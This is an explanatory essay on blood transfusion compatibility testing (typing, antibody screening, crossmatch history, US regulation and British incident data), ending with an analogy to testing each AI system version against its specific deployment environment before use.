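# The transfusion crossmatch as a model for testing an AI system against its deployment environment before use

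## What does a crossmatch test, and what else is checked before blood is given?

A crossmatch is a check that one donor's red blood cells are compatible with one recipient's plasma, the liquid part of the blood. A hospital laboratory does this check before releasing a unit of cells for transfusion. The unit has already passed tests for blood group and infection, but it could still kill a recipient whose blood is incompatible with it. AI developers also test their products before release. Should someone also test each AI system against the particular place where it will run, before it starts work there, and should the law require that test? Hospitals have more than a century of experience with testing whether donor and recipient match, although the crossmatch is now only one of many checks.

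### Why blood from the wrong donor is dangerous

Red cells carry proteins and carbohydrates on their surface, which differ from person to person. Those that can provoke an immune response are called antigens. The immune system responds by making antibodies, proteins in the plasma that each bind to a particular antigen. StatPearls (2024), a reference work for clinicians, lists pregnancy, transfusion and transplantation as the ways people are exposed to foreign red cell antigens. An antibody against another person's red cells is called an alloantibody, and 2% to 4% of the general population have one.

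The ABO groups are a special case because almost everyone past infancy has antibodies to whichever of the A and B antigens their own cells lack, even without an earlier transfusion or pregnancy.

| Group | Antigens on the red cells | Antibodies in the plasma | Red cells the person can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | neither A nor B | anti-A and anti-B | O |
| A | A | anti-B | A or O |
| B | B | anti-A | B or O |
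| AB | A and B | neither | any ABO group |

A first transfusion can therefore be as dangerous as a later one. Anti-A and anti-B are largely IgM, a class of antibody large enough to link red cells together. They also trigger complement, a chain of plasma proteins that breaks cells open. The donor's cells burst inside the blood vessels, which can cause shock, kidney failure, uncontrolled clotting and death within hours. *Evaluation of Pre-Transfusion Crossmatch Test Using Microscanner C3* distinguishes this reaction from the damage caused by other alloantibodies, which mostly happens outside the vessels and produces less severe symptoms.

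Those other antibodies bind to antigens such as Kell, Kidd and Duffy, and most belong to the smaller IgG class. They coat the donor's cells, and the spleen and liver then clear the coated cells from the blood, often over days. If hemolysis (the destruction of red cells) begins more than 24 hours after the transfusion, doctors call it a delayed hemolytic transfusion reaction. A slower reaction can still be harmful, and a patient who already has plenty of such an antibody can react at once.

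Laboratories routinely match one antigen outside the ABO system, the Rh antigen D, whose presence or absence makes a person's blood type "positive" or "negative". D-negative people do not normally have the antibody anti-D, but they may form it after receiving D-positive cells. This matters most for women who may later become pregnant, because anti-D can cross the placenta and destroy the red cells of a D-positive fetus.

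### From the order to the test results

Suppose a surgeon orders two units of red cells for a patient before a heart bypass. The request form gives the patient's name and a unique identifier, the dose, the reason for it, and any earlier transfusions or reactions. A nurse compares the form with the patient's wristband, draws the blood and labels the tubes. The *Association of Anaesthetists guidelines* require the tubes to be labeled at the patient's side.

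These precautions are meant to prevent "wrong blood in tube", where a sample labeled with one patient's name holds another patient's blood. No test can show directly whose blood is in a sample, so the laboratory can catch a swap only when the blood group differs from an earlier result. *Guidelines for pre-transfusion compatibility procedures in blood transfusion laboratories* (Milkins, Berryman and colleagues, 2012) therefore recommended a second sample from every first-time patient, unless the hospital has secure electronic identification or a second sample would delay urgent blood. A second sample will still miss a swap between two people of the same group, in which case the ABO match is right but the antibody results belong to somebody else.

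The laboratory then determines the patient's ABO group in two ways. In forward grouping, a technician adds anti-A and anti-B reagents to the patient's red cells and checks for clumping. In reverse grouping, the technician adds the patient's plasma to reagent A cells and B cells and again checks for clumping. The two results must agree. If the patient is group O, neither reagent clumps the red cells, and the plasma clumps both A and B cells. The technician tests for the D type the same way as in forward grouping, by adding an anti-D reagent to the patient's red cells.

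Milkins and colleagues rank ABO grouping as the most important test on the sample, and they show how easily a person can get it wrong. Some kits run all the reactions side by side in small columns on a card. A technician who reads the card of a group O, D-negative patient from the wrong side will report the patient as AB, D-negative. The patient could then be given red cells of any ABO group, although a group O patient can take only group O cells.

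Typing does not reveal alloantibodies to other antigens, so the laboratory also runs an antibody screen, which tests the patient's plasma against reagent red cells that carry the common blood group antigens. The reagent cells come from a few group O donors because group O cells do not react with the patient's anti-A or anti-B. Under British guidance, for several antigens, at least one reagent cell should come from a donor who inherited the antigen from both parents. Such a cell often carries more of the antigen and reacts more strongly with a weak antibody, whereas the cells in the donated unit may carry only a single dose. This is one reason the guidance treats the screen as more sensitive and reliable than the crossmatch for finding antibodies. However, the screen cannot find an antibody to a rare antigen that none of the reagent cells carries.

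If the screen is positive, the laboratory must identify the antibody by testing the plasma against a larger panel, which has cells from eight or more donors in the British guidance and 11 to 20 cells in StatPearls. Milkins and colleagues accept an identification only if the plasma reacts with at least two cells that have the antigen and fails to react with at least two that lack it. The technician must then rule out other antibodies that the first one could be masking before the laboratory can look for donor units without the antigen. This can take days if the patient has several antibodies.

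Staff also search the patient's past records. A person's ABO group does not normally change (a stem cell transplant is an exception), so a conflict with an old result suggests that one of the two samples came from the wrong patient. The laboratory asks for a new sample, and if the patient cannot wait, it issues group O cells. The record may also show an alloantibody that has since fallen below the level that tests can detect (evanescence). Under British guidance, laboratories treat such a patient as though the antibody were still there, but they can miss the history if it is filed under a duplicate entry, for example one with a misspelled name.

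### The crossmatch itself

Up to this point, the laboratory has tested the patient's blood only against reagents. The physical crossmatch tests it against cells from the actual unit, which the technician takes from a sealed segment of tubing attached to the bag.

The immediate-spin crossmatch is the quick version. *The Prevalence of unexpected antibodies in Saudi's plasma prior blood transfusion* describes how a technician mixes two to four drops of the patient's serum (plasma without its clotting proteins) with one drop of donor cells in salt water, spins the tube at once, and looks for burst cells or clumping. Spinning packs the cells into a small button at the bottom. When the technician gently tilts the tube, compatible cells drift apart and incompatible ones come away in lumps. The test takes minutes and is meant to catch an ABO mismatch. Milkins and colleagues warn that it may fail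 in patients whose anti-A or anti-B is weak, and that it does not detect IgG antibodies.

Finding IgG takes the longer version, the antiglobulin crossmatch:

1. The technician incubates the patient's plasma with the donor's cells at body temperature, for about 45 minutes in the tube method that StatPearls describes. Any IgG that fits an antigen on the cells attaches to them. IgG is too small to pull two cells together, so there is still nothing to see.
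2. Washing removes all the antibody that has not attached.
3. The technician adds antihuman globulin, a reagent made of antibodies against human antibodies. It grips the IgG on one cell and the IgG on the next, and the cells clump.

Poor washing can leave IgG in the fluid, which uses up the reagent and makes an incompatible unit look compatible. To catch this error, laboratories that use tubes add red cells already coated with IgG to every negative test. If these cells do not clump, the test is invalid and the technician repeats it.

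Sometimes the patient's plasma reacts with the donor's cells but with none of the reagent cells. Milkins and colleagues give the likely explanations: the donor has a rare antigen to which the patient has an antibody, the donor's cells were already coated with antibody, or someone picked a unit of the wrong ABO group. In a patient with a known alloantibody, the antiglobulin crossmatch also checks the laboratory's earlier work, since a reaction may mean that the donor's cells carry the matching antigen after all or that the patient has a second antibody. A negative result means only that the plasma contains no detectable antibody to those cells, and some patients with a compatible result still have a reaction.

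Many patients never have a physical crossmatch. Sarode (2026) reports in *Blood Collection* that when the antibody screen is negative, most hospitals use an electronic crossmatch, a computer check of the recorded blood groups and antibody results.

### From the laboratory to the patient

Before the unit leaves the laboratory, staff attach a tag listing the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and blood group, along with the donation number and the donor's blood group. They should print and attach tags for one patient at a time so that they don't swap two patients' tags. They also check the bag for leaks, clots and discolored cells. Any of these is a reason to reject the unit, and a crossmatch would not necessarily reveal them.

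At the bedside, staff compare the tag on the unit with the patient's wristband. This is the last chance to stop a correctly tested unit from going to the wrong person, which is why the British Society for Haematology guideline *Administration of blood components* includes patient identification among its key principles. Staff take the patient's temperature, pulse and breathing rate before the transfusion and check for changes 15 minutes after it starts, because serious reactions typically appear in that time, though delayed reactions appear later. The laboratory keeps the patient's sample for at least three days after the transfusion so that it can repeat the ABO grouping if something goes wrong.

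### How the test arose

Landsteiner had sorted human red cells into three groups, A, B and O, a few years before anyone used the discovery to make transfusion safer. Sandler and Abedalthagafi (2009), in *Historic milestones in the evolution of the crossmatch*, credit the idea of matching to Ludwig Hektoen, a Chicago pathologist. In 1907 he suggested that some transfusions might be dangerous because the recipient's blood would clump the donor's cells, and that doctors could prevent this by matching the two beforehand. Hektoen did not carry out the test himself, but Reuben Ottenberg did in 1908. He mixed a husband's blood with that of his wife, who was the donor, saw no hemolysis, and went ahead with a 17-minute direct transfusion. Ottenberg left no details of his method.

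Doctors were slow to adopt the crossmatch. George Crile, a Cleveland surgeon and a pioneer of direct transfusion, wrote in 1909 that one person's normal blood did quite as well as another's. American hospitals took up the test gradually over the next four decades, and it ended most of the sudden disasters caused by ABO mismatches. But patients who had been pregnant or had received blood before still occasionally had hemolytic reactions after a compatible result. The cause was IgG, which doctors then called "incomplete" antibody because it bound to red cells without clumping them. In 1945 Robin Coombs and his colleagues showed that serum from rabbits immunized against human protein would make the coated cells clump, and laboratories added this antiglobulin step to the crossmatch. For the previous 37 years, a "compatible" result had meant only that the two bloods showed no visible reaction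 when mixed at room temperature.

### The US rule and the age of the sample

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the legal minimum in a rule with the number 21 CFR 606.151. As FDA (2021) prints it, a laboratory's written procedures must include:

- (a) a way of collecting and identifying recipients' samples that makes certain whose they are;
- (b) serum or plasma less than three days old for all testing before transfusion, if the recipient has been pregnant or received a transfusion in the previous three months;
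- (c) procedures that would reveal an incompatibility between the donor's type of cell and the recipient's type of serum or plasma;
- (d) a test of the recipient's cells against the donor's serum, the "minor crossmatch", for any unit whose donor has not had an adequate antibody screen.

A further paragraph covers life-threatening emergencies. FindLaw's *Compatibility testing* (2025) gives the same wording as current in January 2025.

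Paragraph (c) no longer requires an American hospital to mix the patient's plasma with the donor's cells. In the 1990s, the FDA text required a test of the donor's cells with the recipient's serum, using a method that included the antiglobulin step. FDA's *Revisions to the Requirements Applicable to Blood, Blood Components, and Source Plasma* (1999) dropped that requirement to allow the immediate-spin and electronic crossmatches. The new draft still used the phrase "tests performed", which a strict reader might have taken to exclude a computer check, so FDA's *Revisions to the Requirements Applicable to Blood, Blood Components, and Source Plasma* (2001) changed "tests" to "procedures".

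The time limit in paragraph (b) and the reason for it have also changed. FDA's *Final Regulations for Collection, Processing and Storage* (1975) set a limit of 48 hours for every patient. The agency's reasons concerned the condition of the sample. It had data showing that antibodies were still detectable in serum about that old, and it worried that older refrigerated serum could pick up airborne microbes, some of which make red cells clump and cause false positives.

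The present limit exists because the patient's blood can change after the sample is taken. Transfusion and pregnancy expose the immune system to foreign red cells. It may respond by making a new antibody, or by quickly making more of an old one that had fallen below detectable levels. Milkins and colleagues point out that nobody can predict whether or when this will happen. A sample taken on Monday can give an accurate negative result, but by Friday the patient's plasma may contain an antibody that destroys the donor's cells. Limiting the sample's age keeps the tested blood close to the blood that the donor's cells will meet. British guidance counts the three days up to the transfusion, so if the sample is already a day old, the blood must be transfused within two days. The guidance also applies the limit to patients whose history is uncertain.

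A patient who has not recently had a transfusion or been pregnant is much less likely to have a new antibody, so the sample stays valid for longer. StatPearls allows up to a month before surgery, and Britain allows up to three months if the laboratory freezes the plasma.

The three-day limit is partly a convention, since antibodies do not develop on a fixed schedule. The British guidance lets a hematologist extend it to seven days for a patient who has had many transfusions without forming an alloantibody, after a written risk assessment that must be reviewed every year. It allows similar flexibility for some pregnant women who need blood on standby, because the amount of fetal blood that reaches the mother is often too small to start an immune response. Frequent resampling also has drawbacks, and *Prevalence and timing of changes in antibody screening during pregnancy* (Dreyfuss, Yahalom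 and colleagues, 2024) mentions a higher risk of anemia in high-risk pregnancies and more work for the blood bank.

### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training on data. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is a model together with the software that makes it usable, such as an interface, safety filters and connections that let it search files or send messages. The deployment environment consists of the users, tasks, data, instructions, tools, permissions and other software that the system works with. If two hospitals buy the same system to summarize patient records, they use it in different deployment environments, because their records, staff and rules about which files the system may open will differ. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model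 or system before it goes into use, whether a developer tests it on a standard set of problems or a hospital tests it on its own past cases.

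## How much does the crossmatch protect patients, and what does it miss?

When laboratories adopted Coombs's antiglobulin step, mixing the donor's cells with the patient's plasma was their main defense against a hemolytic reaction. For most patients today, a physical crossmatch adds little to ABO grouping and the antibody screen. The worst remaining mismatches usually happen because someone drew the sample from the wrong patient or gave the donor blood to the wrong patient. Others involve antibodies that no test could have detected at the time. For using the crossmatch as a model for testing AI systems, these failures matter as much as the successes.

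### How the antibody screen took over

Companies began selling reagent red cells for antibody screening in the United States in the late 1950s and early 1960s. AABB, the association that sets standards for American blood banks, accepted them for a limited role in 1962. *Historic milestones in the evolution of the crossmatch* recounts one critic's objection that stored reagent cells might be in poorer condition than fresh donor cells and lack some important antigens. The worry about missing antigens was justified, although the resulting reactions are very rare.

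Laboratories came to rely on the screen as its sensitivity improved, and Sandler and Abedalthagafi call what followed the "rise and fall" of the crossmatch. The screen also saves work, because it covers every unit the patient may need, while a physical crossmatch must be repeated for each unit. One hospital cut its compatibility testing costs by 40% when it dropped the physical crossmatch for patients with a negative screen. It would have saved 30% if it had kept the quick immediate-spin version for them.

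Judd and colleagues at the University of Michigan twice studied how much safety hospitals give up when they drop testing steps. In 1992 they considered dropping the reading that technicians take after warming the plasma and cells to body temperature. They kept it because about 25 of their patients a year had Rh, Kell or Kidd antibodies that showed up only at that reading. Seven years later they used published data to estimate, for each step, how often their hospital would transfuse an incompatible unit if it dropped that step.

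| Step dropped | Incompatible units transfused as a result |
|---|---|
| Antiglobulin crossmatch | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Reading at body temperature | about 1 in 2,400 |
| Direct antiglobulin test (for antibody already on the patient's own red cells) | about 1 in 13,000 |

The figure of 1 in 2,000 counts incompatible units, many of which do no visible harm. *Pathology Consultation on Electronic Crossmatch* (Mazepa, Raval and Park, 2014) cites a review of nearly 400 patients who had antibodies against their own red cells or antibodies of a type that rarely causes harm. They received blood despite incompatible physical crossmatches, and their hospitals recorded no adverse events. That result does not extend to Rh or Kidd antibodies, which can destroy donor cells quickly.

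British hospitals report errors, near misses and reactions to a national scheme called Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), whose data give a rough check. At Judd's rate, every million units issued without an antiglobulin crossmatch would include 500 incompatible ones. Yet Tomlinson, Danaee and colleagues, in *Haemolytic Transfusion Reactions (HTR)*, count only 59 hemolytic reactions in 2025, excluding those caused by ABO errors, in a country that uses the electronic crossmatch widely. Some reactions certainly go unnoticed. In the reports from 2015, covered by Milkins (2025) in *Haemolytic Transfusion Reactions (HTR)*, 19 of 26 delayed reactions had no obvious symptoms and were found only through laboratory results. Even so, in patients with a negative screen, the antiglobulin crossmatch probably prevents harm at a rate far below 1 in 2,000.

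### Who can have an electronic crossmatch

The University of Michigan introduced the electronic crossmatch in 1992, and by 1995 a report had covered more than 138,000 of them with no ABO-incompatible transfusions. This was good evidence that the method worked, but not that it was as safe as the best current practice. With no failures in 138,000 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 46,000, whereas the United Kingdom's recent rate of ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions, from all causes, is about 1 in 360,000.

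Mazepa and colleagues and the University of Alberta's *Electronic (Computerized) Crossmatch* give much the same conditions for using it:

- The laboratory has determined the patient's ABO group twice, at least once on a current sample. The other result can come from an older record, a second sample or a retest of the same sample.
- Neither the current screen nor the patient's record shows a clinically significant antibody, meaning one that shortens the survival of transfused red cells.
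- The patient has no unexplained conflict between ABO results.
- Staff have confirmed the donor unit's ABO group and entered it in the computer.
- The hospital has validated the computer system on site, and the system warns staff if the unit and patient are ABO-incompatible or if the unit's label conflicts with its confirmed group.

A positive antibody screen does not always rule out the electronic crossmatch. Mazepa and colleagues describe a 55-year-old woman awaiting gallbladder surgery whose screen revealed anti-M. The antibody did not clump cells at body temperature, so the doctors judged it harmless and used the electronic crossmatch. She received one unit without hemolysis.

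The computer crossmatch may catch ABO errors more reliably than the immediate-spin crossmatch. In the tube, a very strong antibody can sometimes fail to clump cells, and unrelated proteins can make compatible cells stick together. The computer crossmatch avoids both problems, but it depends on correct records and on staff applying the rules. *Incorrect Blood Component Transfused (IBCT)* (Swarbrick, Tuckley and Wroe, 2026) reports 20 testing errors in 2025 in which British laboratories issued red cells electronically when they should not have.

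### The wrong patient

Suppose a nurse draws blood from a group A patient and labels the tube with the name of a group O patient. The laboratory types the blood as group A and crossmatches a group A unit against it. The crossmatch correctly shows that the unit is compatible with the blood in the tube, but transfusing it could kill the patient named on the label. A repeat crossmatch or a more sensitive one on the same tube would give the same result.

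This error is called wrong blood in tube, and it is common. In *Headline Data*, Narayan, Hughes and Poles count 37 transfusions of ABO-incompatible red cells in the United Kingdom from 2016 to 2025, and 2,949 near misses that could have led to one. The vast majority of the near misses were cases of wrong blood in tube.

Hospitals reported 992 cases of wrong blood in tube in 2025, the most SHOT has received in a year. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) gives the main cause as failure to identify the patient properly when drawing blood (394 cases), followed by labeling the tube away from the patient (335). In one case, the request form had the wrong bed number, so a member of staff drew blood from whoever was in that bed. In another, one doctor drew the blood and gave it to a second doctor to label. The second doctor had no access to the printer and passed it to a nurse, who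 was reluctant to label a sample drawn by somebody else but worried that a delay would cancel the surgery.

Laboratories caught most of the 992 errors while testing the sample or authorizing the results, often because the blood group differed from an earlier one. In 49 cases the error was found only after testing, because the two patients had the same blood group or the laboratory had no earlier record. In 336 of the 719 reports that gave both blood groups, the patient could have received ABO-incompatible red cells.

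British guidance recommends a second sample for first-time patients, which guards against such swaps and also exposes old mistakes. In 58 of the 992 cases, the sample already on file was the wrong one. But staff have to take discrepancies seriously. One midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the full date of birth did not match, assumed a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory found the mistake later because the blood groups disagreed.

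The true number of these errors is uncertain. A 2022 audit, summarized in NHSBT's *2022 blood sample labelling key points*, found 92 in one month and warned that hospitals may not report all of them to SHOT. Neither the audit nor SHOT can count swaps that nobody notices.

When patients actually receive ABO-incompatible red cells, by contrast, the first error usually comes after the laboratory has finished its work. Between 2015 and 2025, British hospitals reported 44 of these transfusions. Three patients died and 12 suffered serious harm. In 17 cases the first error occurred when someone collected the unit from storage, and in 20 it occurred when someone gave the unit to the patient. The laboratory's tests and old records may reveal a mislabeled sample, but after collection the bedside check is often the only one left.

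Swarbrick and colleagues describe how this happened to two patients on one ward in 2025. One was group A, the other was group B, and each needed one unit. Hospital policy was to collect one unit at a time, but the porter brought both, thinking this was acceptable because they were for the same ward. Staff checked the units at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, and each patient received the other's blood. The group A patient quickly became very ill and needed intensive care and blood filtration for nine days. Staff found the error only after hearing that the group B patient was unwell too. Both patients were wearing wristbands, but nobody used the ward's electronic scanners.

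Many people share an ABO group, so blood given to the wrong patient is often compatible by chance. In 2025, British hospitals stopped 77 transfusions that were about to go to the wrong patient, and 57 of those units would have been ABO-compatible. A count of ABO-incompatible transfusions therefore greatly understates how often staff mix up patients.

In France and Germany, staff test ABO compatibility again at the bedside as well as checking the patient's identity, as the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Frequency and Causes of ABO-Incompatible Transfusion of Red Blood Cells* explains, while British hospitals rely on the identity check. The results do not clearly favor either approach. Narayan and colleagues give rates of ABO-incompatible transfusion per 100,000 units of 0.19 in France, 0.28 in the United Kingdom and 0.71 in Germany. Reporting may differ between the countries, but if the bedside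 test were decisive, Germany should have a lower rate than the United Kingdom. In every ABO-incompatible transfusion in the comparison from France and Germany, staff carried out both the identity check and the compatibility test incorrectly.

The comparison, whose conclusions America's Blood Centers reprinted, describes the bedside test as slow, complicated and prone to error, and favors electronic identification at every step. That seems the better choice, since a scanner checks the link between the patient and the unit, which is where the errors happen. Staff still have to use it, however. They had used a computer system to collect the blood in 13 of the 29 collection errors behind wrong transfusions in 2025. Checklists have a similarly mixed record. Staff had completed one in 31 of 53 wrong transfusions caused by clinical errors, but checklists also caught 50 errors before the blood reached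 the patient.

### Antibodies that fade

Even when the sample comes from the right patient, it may contain too little antibody to detect. After a first exposure to a foreign antigen, the immune system usually takes weeks to make enough antibody for a screen to detect. The level peaks and then declines over months or years, sometimes until routine tests can no longer detect it (evanescence). But the immune system retains a memory of the antigen, and if the patient later receives cells that carry it, antibody production restarts within days and the new antibody attacks the donor cells still in circulation.

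*Delayed Hemolytic Transfusion Reaction With Acute Kidney Injury Due to Anti-E Antibody* (Panja and Upreti, 2025) describes a 43-year-old woman who received two units for severe anemia after a negative antibody screen. About a week later she was exhausted and breathless, with blood in her urine and reduced kidney function. A reference laboratory found anti-E, and records showed that one unit carried the E antigen. She had reacted to transfusions twice before, but nobody could find details or antibody results from those episodes. She recovered with supportive care.

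Estimates of how quickly antibodies disappear vary with the patients, the tests and the length of follow-up. *Red cell allo- and autoimmunisation in transfused sickle cell and cancer patients* cites a figure of 25% within a median of 10 months. *Impact of Rh five-antigen–matched transfusion on alloimmunization and clinical outcomes*, a randomized trial, followed patients who needed repeated transfusions. Among the 50 patients with antibodies in the control group, 36% no longer had detectable antibodies at 12 months and 62% at 24 months. These percentages deserve some caution, because the paper also reports that this group never reached its median time to disappearance, which is hard to reconcile with 62%. Antibodies later reappeared in four of these patients.

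In the same trial, other patients received red cells matched for five Rh antigens. Their antibodies faded faster, with 83% undetectable at 12 months, plausibly because matched blood exposed the immune system to the antigens less often. A negative screen in such a patient may mean only that the patient hasn't been exposed to the antigen recently.

Some antibodies fade more readily than others. In *Evanescence and persistence of red blood cell antibodies over time*, Bogdanic, Raos and colleagues (2025) followed 656 alloantibodies in 544 patients. Anti-Jka, anti-C and anti-M disappeared most often, and anti-D and anti-Fya least often. Anti-Jka belongs to the Kidd group, whose antibodies are dangerous partly because they are easy to miss. Kidd antibodies are also the most frequent cause of delayed reactions in the British reports.

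An antibody screen can miss an antibody if it is done too early or too late. In *Detection rate of blood group alloimmunization based on real-world testing practices*, Stack and Tormey (2016) examined when 100 randomly chosen patients at a general hospital, who had received 561 units between them, next had an antibody screen.

| Antibody screens after the transfusion | Share of units |
|---|---|
| None, or only within the first 30 days | 48.3% |
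| Between 30 and 112 days only | 10.3% |
| After 112 days only | 28.7% |
| Both between 30 and 112 days and later | 12.7% |

They combined these intervals with curves, fitted to earlier data, for how fast antibodies appear and fade. From this they estimated that the hospital would detect only 31.6% of the antibodies its patients formed. The estimate comes from a model of one hospital, and an undetected antibody does harm only if the patient later receives the matching antigen. Still, the estimate implies that a patient's record often shows no antibodies because nobody tested at the right time.

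Tomlinson and colleagues count 59 hemolytic reactions for 2025, of which 33 were delayed, 10 were acute, and 16 were hyperhemolysis, in which the patient's own red cells break down along with the donor's. Most patients with delayed reactions escaped serious harm, but three became seriously ill and one died. Many of these reactions involved an old antibody that the tests before transfusion had not detected. In six hemolytic reactions, another hospital or a shared database had a record of the antibody, but the staff treating the patient did not see it in time.

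A physical crossmatch would seldom help here because it uses the same plasma as the screen. If the plasma holds too little antibody to react with reagent cells chosen for strong antigens, it will probably not react with the donor's cells either. This is why a past antibody permanently bars a patient from the electronic crossmatch, and why laboratories must also choose units without the antigen. More sensitive methods would find some of the fading antibodies, and a screen one to four months after each transfusion would find many more. Bogdanic and colleagues also suggest matching donors and patients for more antigens and sharing antibody results between hospitals.

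Modern screens are more sensitive, so they also pick up many weak reactions that fit no known antibody, which laboratories tend to regard as a nuisance. Mazepa and colleagues cite a study in which 15% of repeat samples from patients with such reactions contained a clinically significant antibody. Swarbrick and colleagues describe a 2025 British case in which a scientist working alone, with several urgent requests waiting, dismissed a weak reaction as nonspecific and crossmatched an ordinary unit. The patient had a reaction soon after the transfusion began. A second look at the existing panel results pointed to anti-Jkb, which had reacted only with cells from donors who inherited the antigen from both parents. The local rules for excluding an antibody required more care than the scientist took.

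### Antibodies that the transfusion causes

The antibody may also not exist yet. Each unit exposes the patient to foreign antigens, and *The Development and Consequences of Red Blood Cell Alloimmunization* (Arthur and Stowell, 2022) puts the average chance of a new alloantibody at about 0.4% per unit. If every unit carried the same independent risk, a patient who received 20 units would have about an 8% chance of forming at least one.

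The risk of forming an antibody after transfusion varies greatly between patients. Some never form one despite many transfusions, and others form several. Genes affect the risk, and so does the patient's condition at the time of transfusion. People who receive blood during a fever are more likely to form antibodies, perhaps because inflammation has already primed the immune system. Drugs that suppress immunity lower the risk. Patients with sickle cell disease have a particularly high risk. *Global Prevalence of Alloimmunization in Adults with Sickle Cell Disease* includes studies that found antibodies in 13% to 52% of adults with the disease.

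A crossmatch cannot detect an antibody that the patient develops only after the transfusion. Testing a fresh sample before the next transfusion can reveal it, which is why samples have a three-day limit. The new test protects the patient from a second incompatible unit but does not undo the immunization, which can make compatible blood hard to find for the rest of the patient's life.

The consequences can also extend to later pregnancies. In one of the British cases from 2025, a laboratory gave a woman a unit carrying the K antigen after a cesarean section, although it should have selected a K-negative one. Tests in her next pregnancy found anti-K, an antibody that can harm a fetus, and she decided not to have more children. The K-positive unit could have passed any crossmatch, because she had no anti-K when she received it.

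Prevention therefore depends on choosing donors whose antigens resemble the patient's. British laboratories match for the K antigen in women who may become pregnant, and many hospitals match for more antigens in patients with sickle cell disease. The value of matching depends on the local population. The Kenyan study of sickle cell and cancer patients found few antibodies, and attributed this partly to small numbers of transfusions and partly to donors and patients having similar Rh and Kell antigens. It concluded that neither routine screening nor extended matching was justified there for the time being.

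### Antibodies to rare antigens

A physical crossmatch can detect antibodies to rare antigens that the screen misses, because manufacturers cannot include every rare antigen in the reagent cells. The best-known example is Wra, an antigen that about 1 in 1,000 white people carry. The antibody against it, anti-Wra, is much more common and is found in about 1% of blood donors, including people never exposed to the antigen through transfusion or pregnancy.

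Milkins describes the death of an elderly man with a bone marrow disorder in 2015. His antibody screen was negative and the laboratory issued his blood electronically. After receiving 160 mL he developed severe back and abdominal pain. Staff stopped the transfusion at once, but he died about 12 hours later. The screen was still negative afterwards. The laboratory found the incompatibility only when it ran an antiglobulin crossmatch with the unit, and further tests identified anti-Wra. A literature search found no earlier report of a death from this antibody.

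An antiglobulin crossmatch before the transfusion would very likely have saved him. But a 2002 estimate put the risk of such a reaction when the test is omitted at between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in a million transfusions. Hemovigilance reports from four countries for 2006 to 2022 later gave a figure of about 1 in a million. They covered 255 acute and 385 delayed hemolytic reactions. Antibodies to rare antigens caused 32 of the acute reactions, including 19 caused by anti-Wra, and only 1.6% of the delayed ones. One of the reactions caused by anti-Wra was probably fatal. *Haemolytic transfusion reactions caused by non‐ABO red cell antibodies* (Espinosa, 2024) reports two deaths in Norway, one from anti-Wra and one from an antibody that nobody could identify.

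These figures may be too low. The antibodies behind 60% of the acute reactions in the four-country data were never characterized, and some could have been antibodies to rare antigens. By a rough calculation, incompatible pairs also appear to be more common than reactions. If 1 in 100 patients has anti-Wra and 1 in 1,000 units carries the antigen, about 1 transfusion in 100,000 pairs the two. Either most of these transfusions do little harm or hospitals miss many of the reactions, and both are probably partly true.

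In 2025, anti-Wra caused one of the 10 acute hemolytic reactions in the British data. Restoring the antiglobulin crossmatch for every patient would prevent most such cases, but would require perhaps a million extra tests for each reaction avoided. Each test would use staff time and could delay the blood.

If laboratories added Wra-positive cells to the screen, about 1% of patients would test positive for an antibody that would almost never matter. Laboratories would have to investigate them all, so this may not be the cheaper option it appears to be. The case for adding an antigen is stronger where more donors carry it. A Chinese study, *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China*, makes the point that the safety of electronic crossmatching depends on which antigens the screening cells cover.

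It is sensible for most hospitals to accept the small risk and investigate if a patient has a reaction. Milkins recommends a physical crossmatch after an acute hemolytic reaction, even if the screen is negative. The laboratory can then flag the patient as unsuitable for electronic issue, which would prevent a second reaction.

### Harms that a compatible unit can cause

Compatible blood can still kill a patient who receives too much of it. Transfusion adds fluid to the circulation, and if the heart or kidneys cannot handle the extra volume, fluid backs up into the lungs. This is called circulatory overload. Grey and Firth (2026), in *Transfusion-Associated Circulatory Overload (TACO)*, report 214 British cases in 2025, including 24 deaths.

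Those 24 were the largest group among the 54 deaths that SHOT linked to transfusion that year. Delays in giving blood accounted for 15 and hemolytic reactions for six, while none of the year's ABO-incompatible transfusions was fatal. The comparison needs care because reviewers rated the transfusion's role in the overload deaths as probable in five cases and only possible in 19, and many of these patients were already seriously ill. The only death that reviewers attributed to transfusion with certainty followed a hemolytic reaction. Compatibility testing is still important, since the low number of deaths from incompatibility partly reflects how well blood grouping and the screen work.

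Doctors guard against overload by deciding whether the patient needs blood, and how much. Grey and Firth found signs of an unnecessary or excessive transfusion in 101 of the 214 cases, although the hospitals had judged 184 of the transfusions justified. SHOT recommends a short assessment before the transfusion to check for heart failure, kidney disease, low body protein and similar risks. If the patient has any of these, doctors can postpone the transfusion, adjust the dose to body weight, or give one unit and examine the patient before ordering another.

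One patient who died weighed 64 kg and had heart failure and a narrowed heart valve. Staff completed the risk assessment and identified the dangers, but still gave two units. The patient's hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, rose from 80 to 117 grams per liter, well above the recommended maximum of 90 for a patient in that condition. The patient's lungs filled with fluid, and the death certificate listed circulatory overload.

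## What would the equivalent test for an AI system be?

The equivalent of a crossmatch for an AI system is to run the exact version a site plans to use on a sample of that site's own work and count the failures. Below, "pairing" means a version together with its deployment environment, and "compatibility test" means the test of a pairing before use. The blood bank's other checks also have AI counterparts.

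| Transfusion | AI system |
|---|---|
| Unit of donor cells | One fixed version of the system |
| Recipient | Deployment environment |
| ABO and D typing | General benchmarks |
| Antibody screen | Standard battery of tests for known hazards |
| Crossmatch | Compatibility test: this version on samples from this environment |
| Comparing the unit's tag with the wristband | Confirming that the installed version is the tested one |

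A crossmatch uses cells from the actual unit of blood. Likewise, a result for last year's version of an AI system, or for a larger model from the same company, doesn't count as a compatibility test of the version on offer. A change on the recipient's side also creates a new pairing, such as when a hospital rewrites the system's instructions or lets it open another database. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formally treats a system's behavior as a function of its whole configuration: code, data, model, prompt and the software it runs on.

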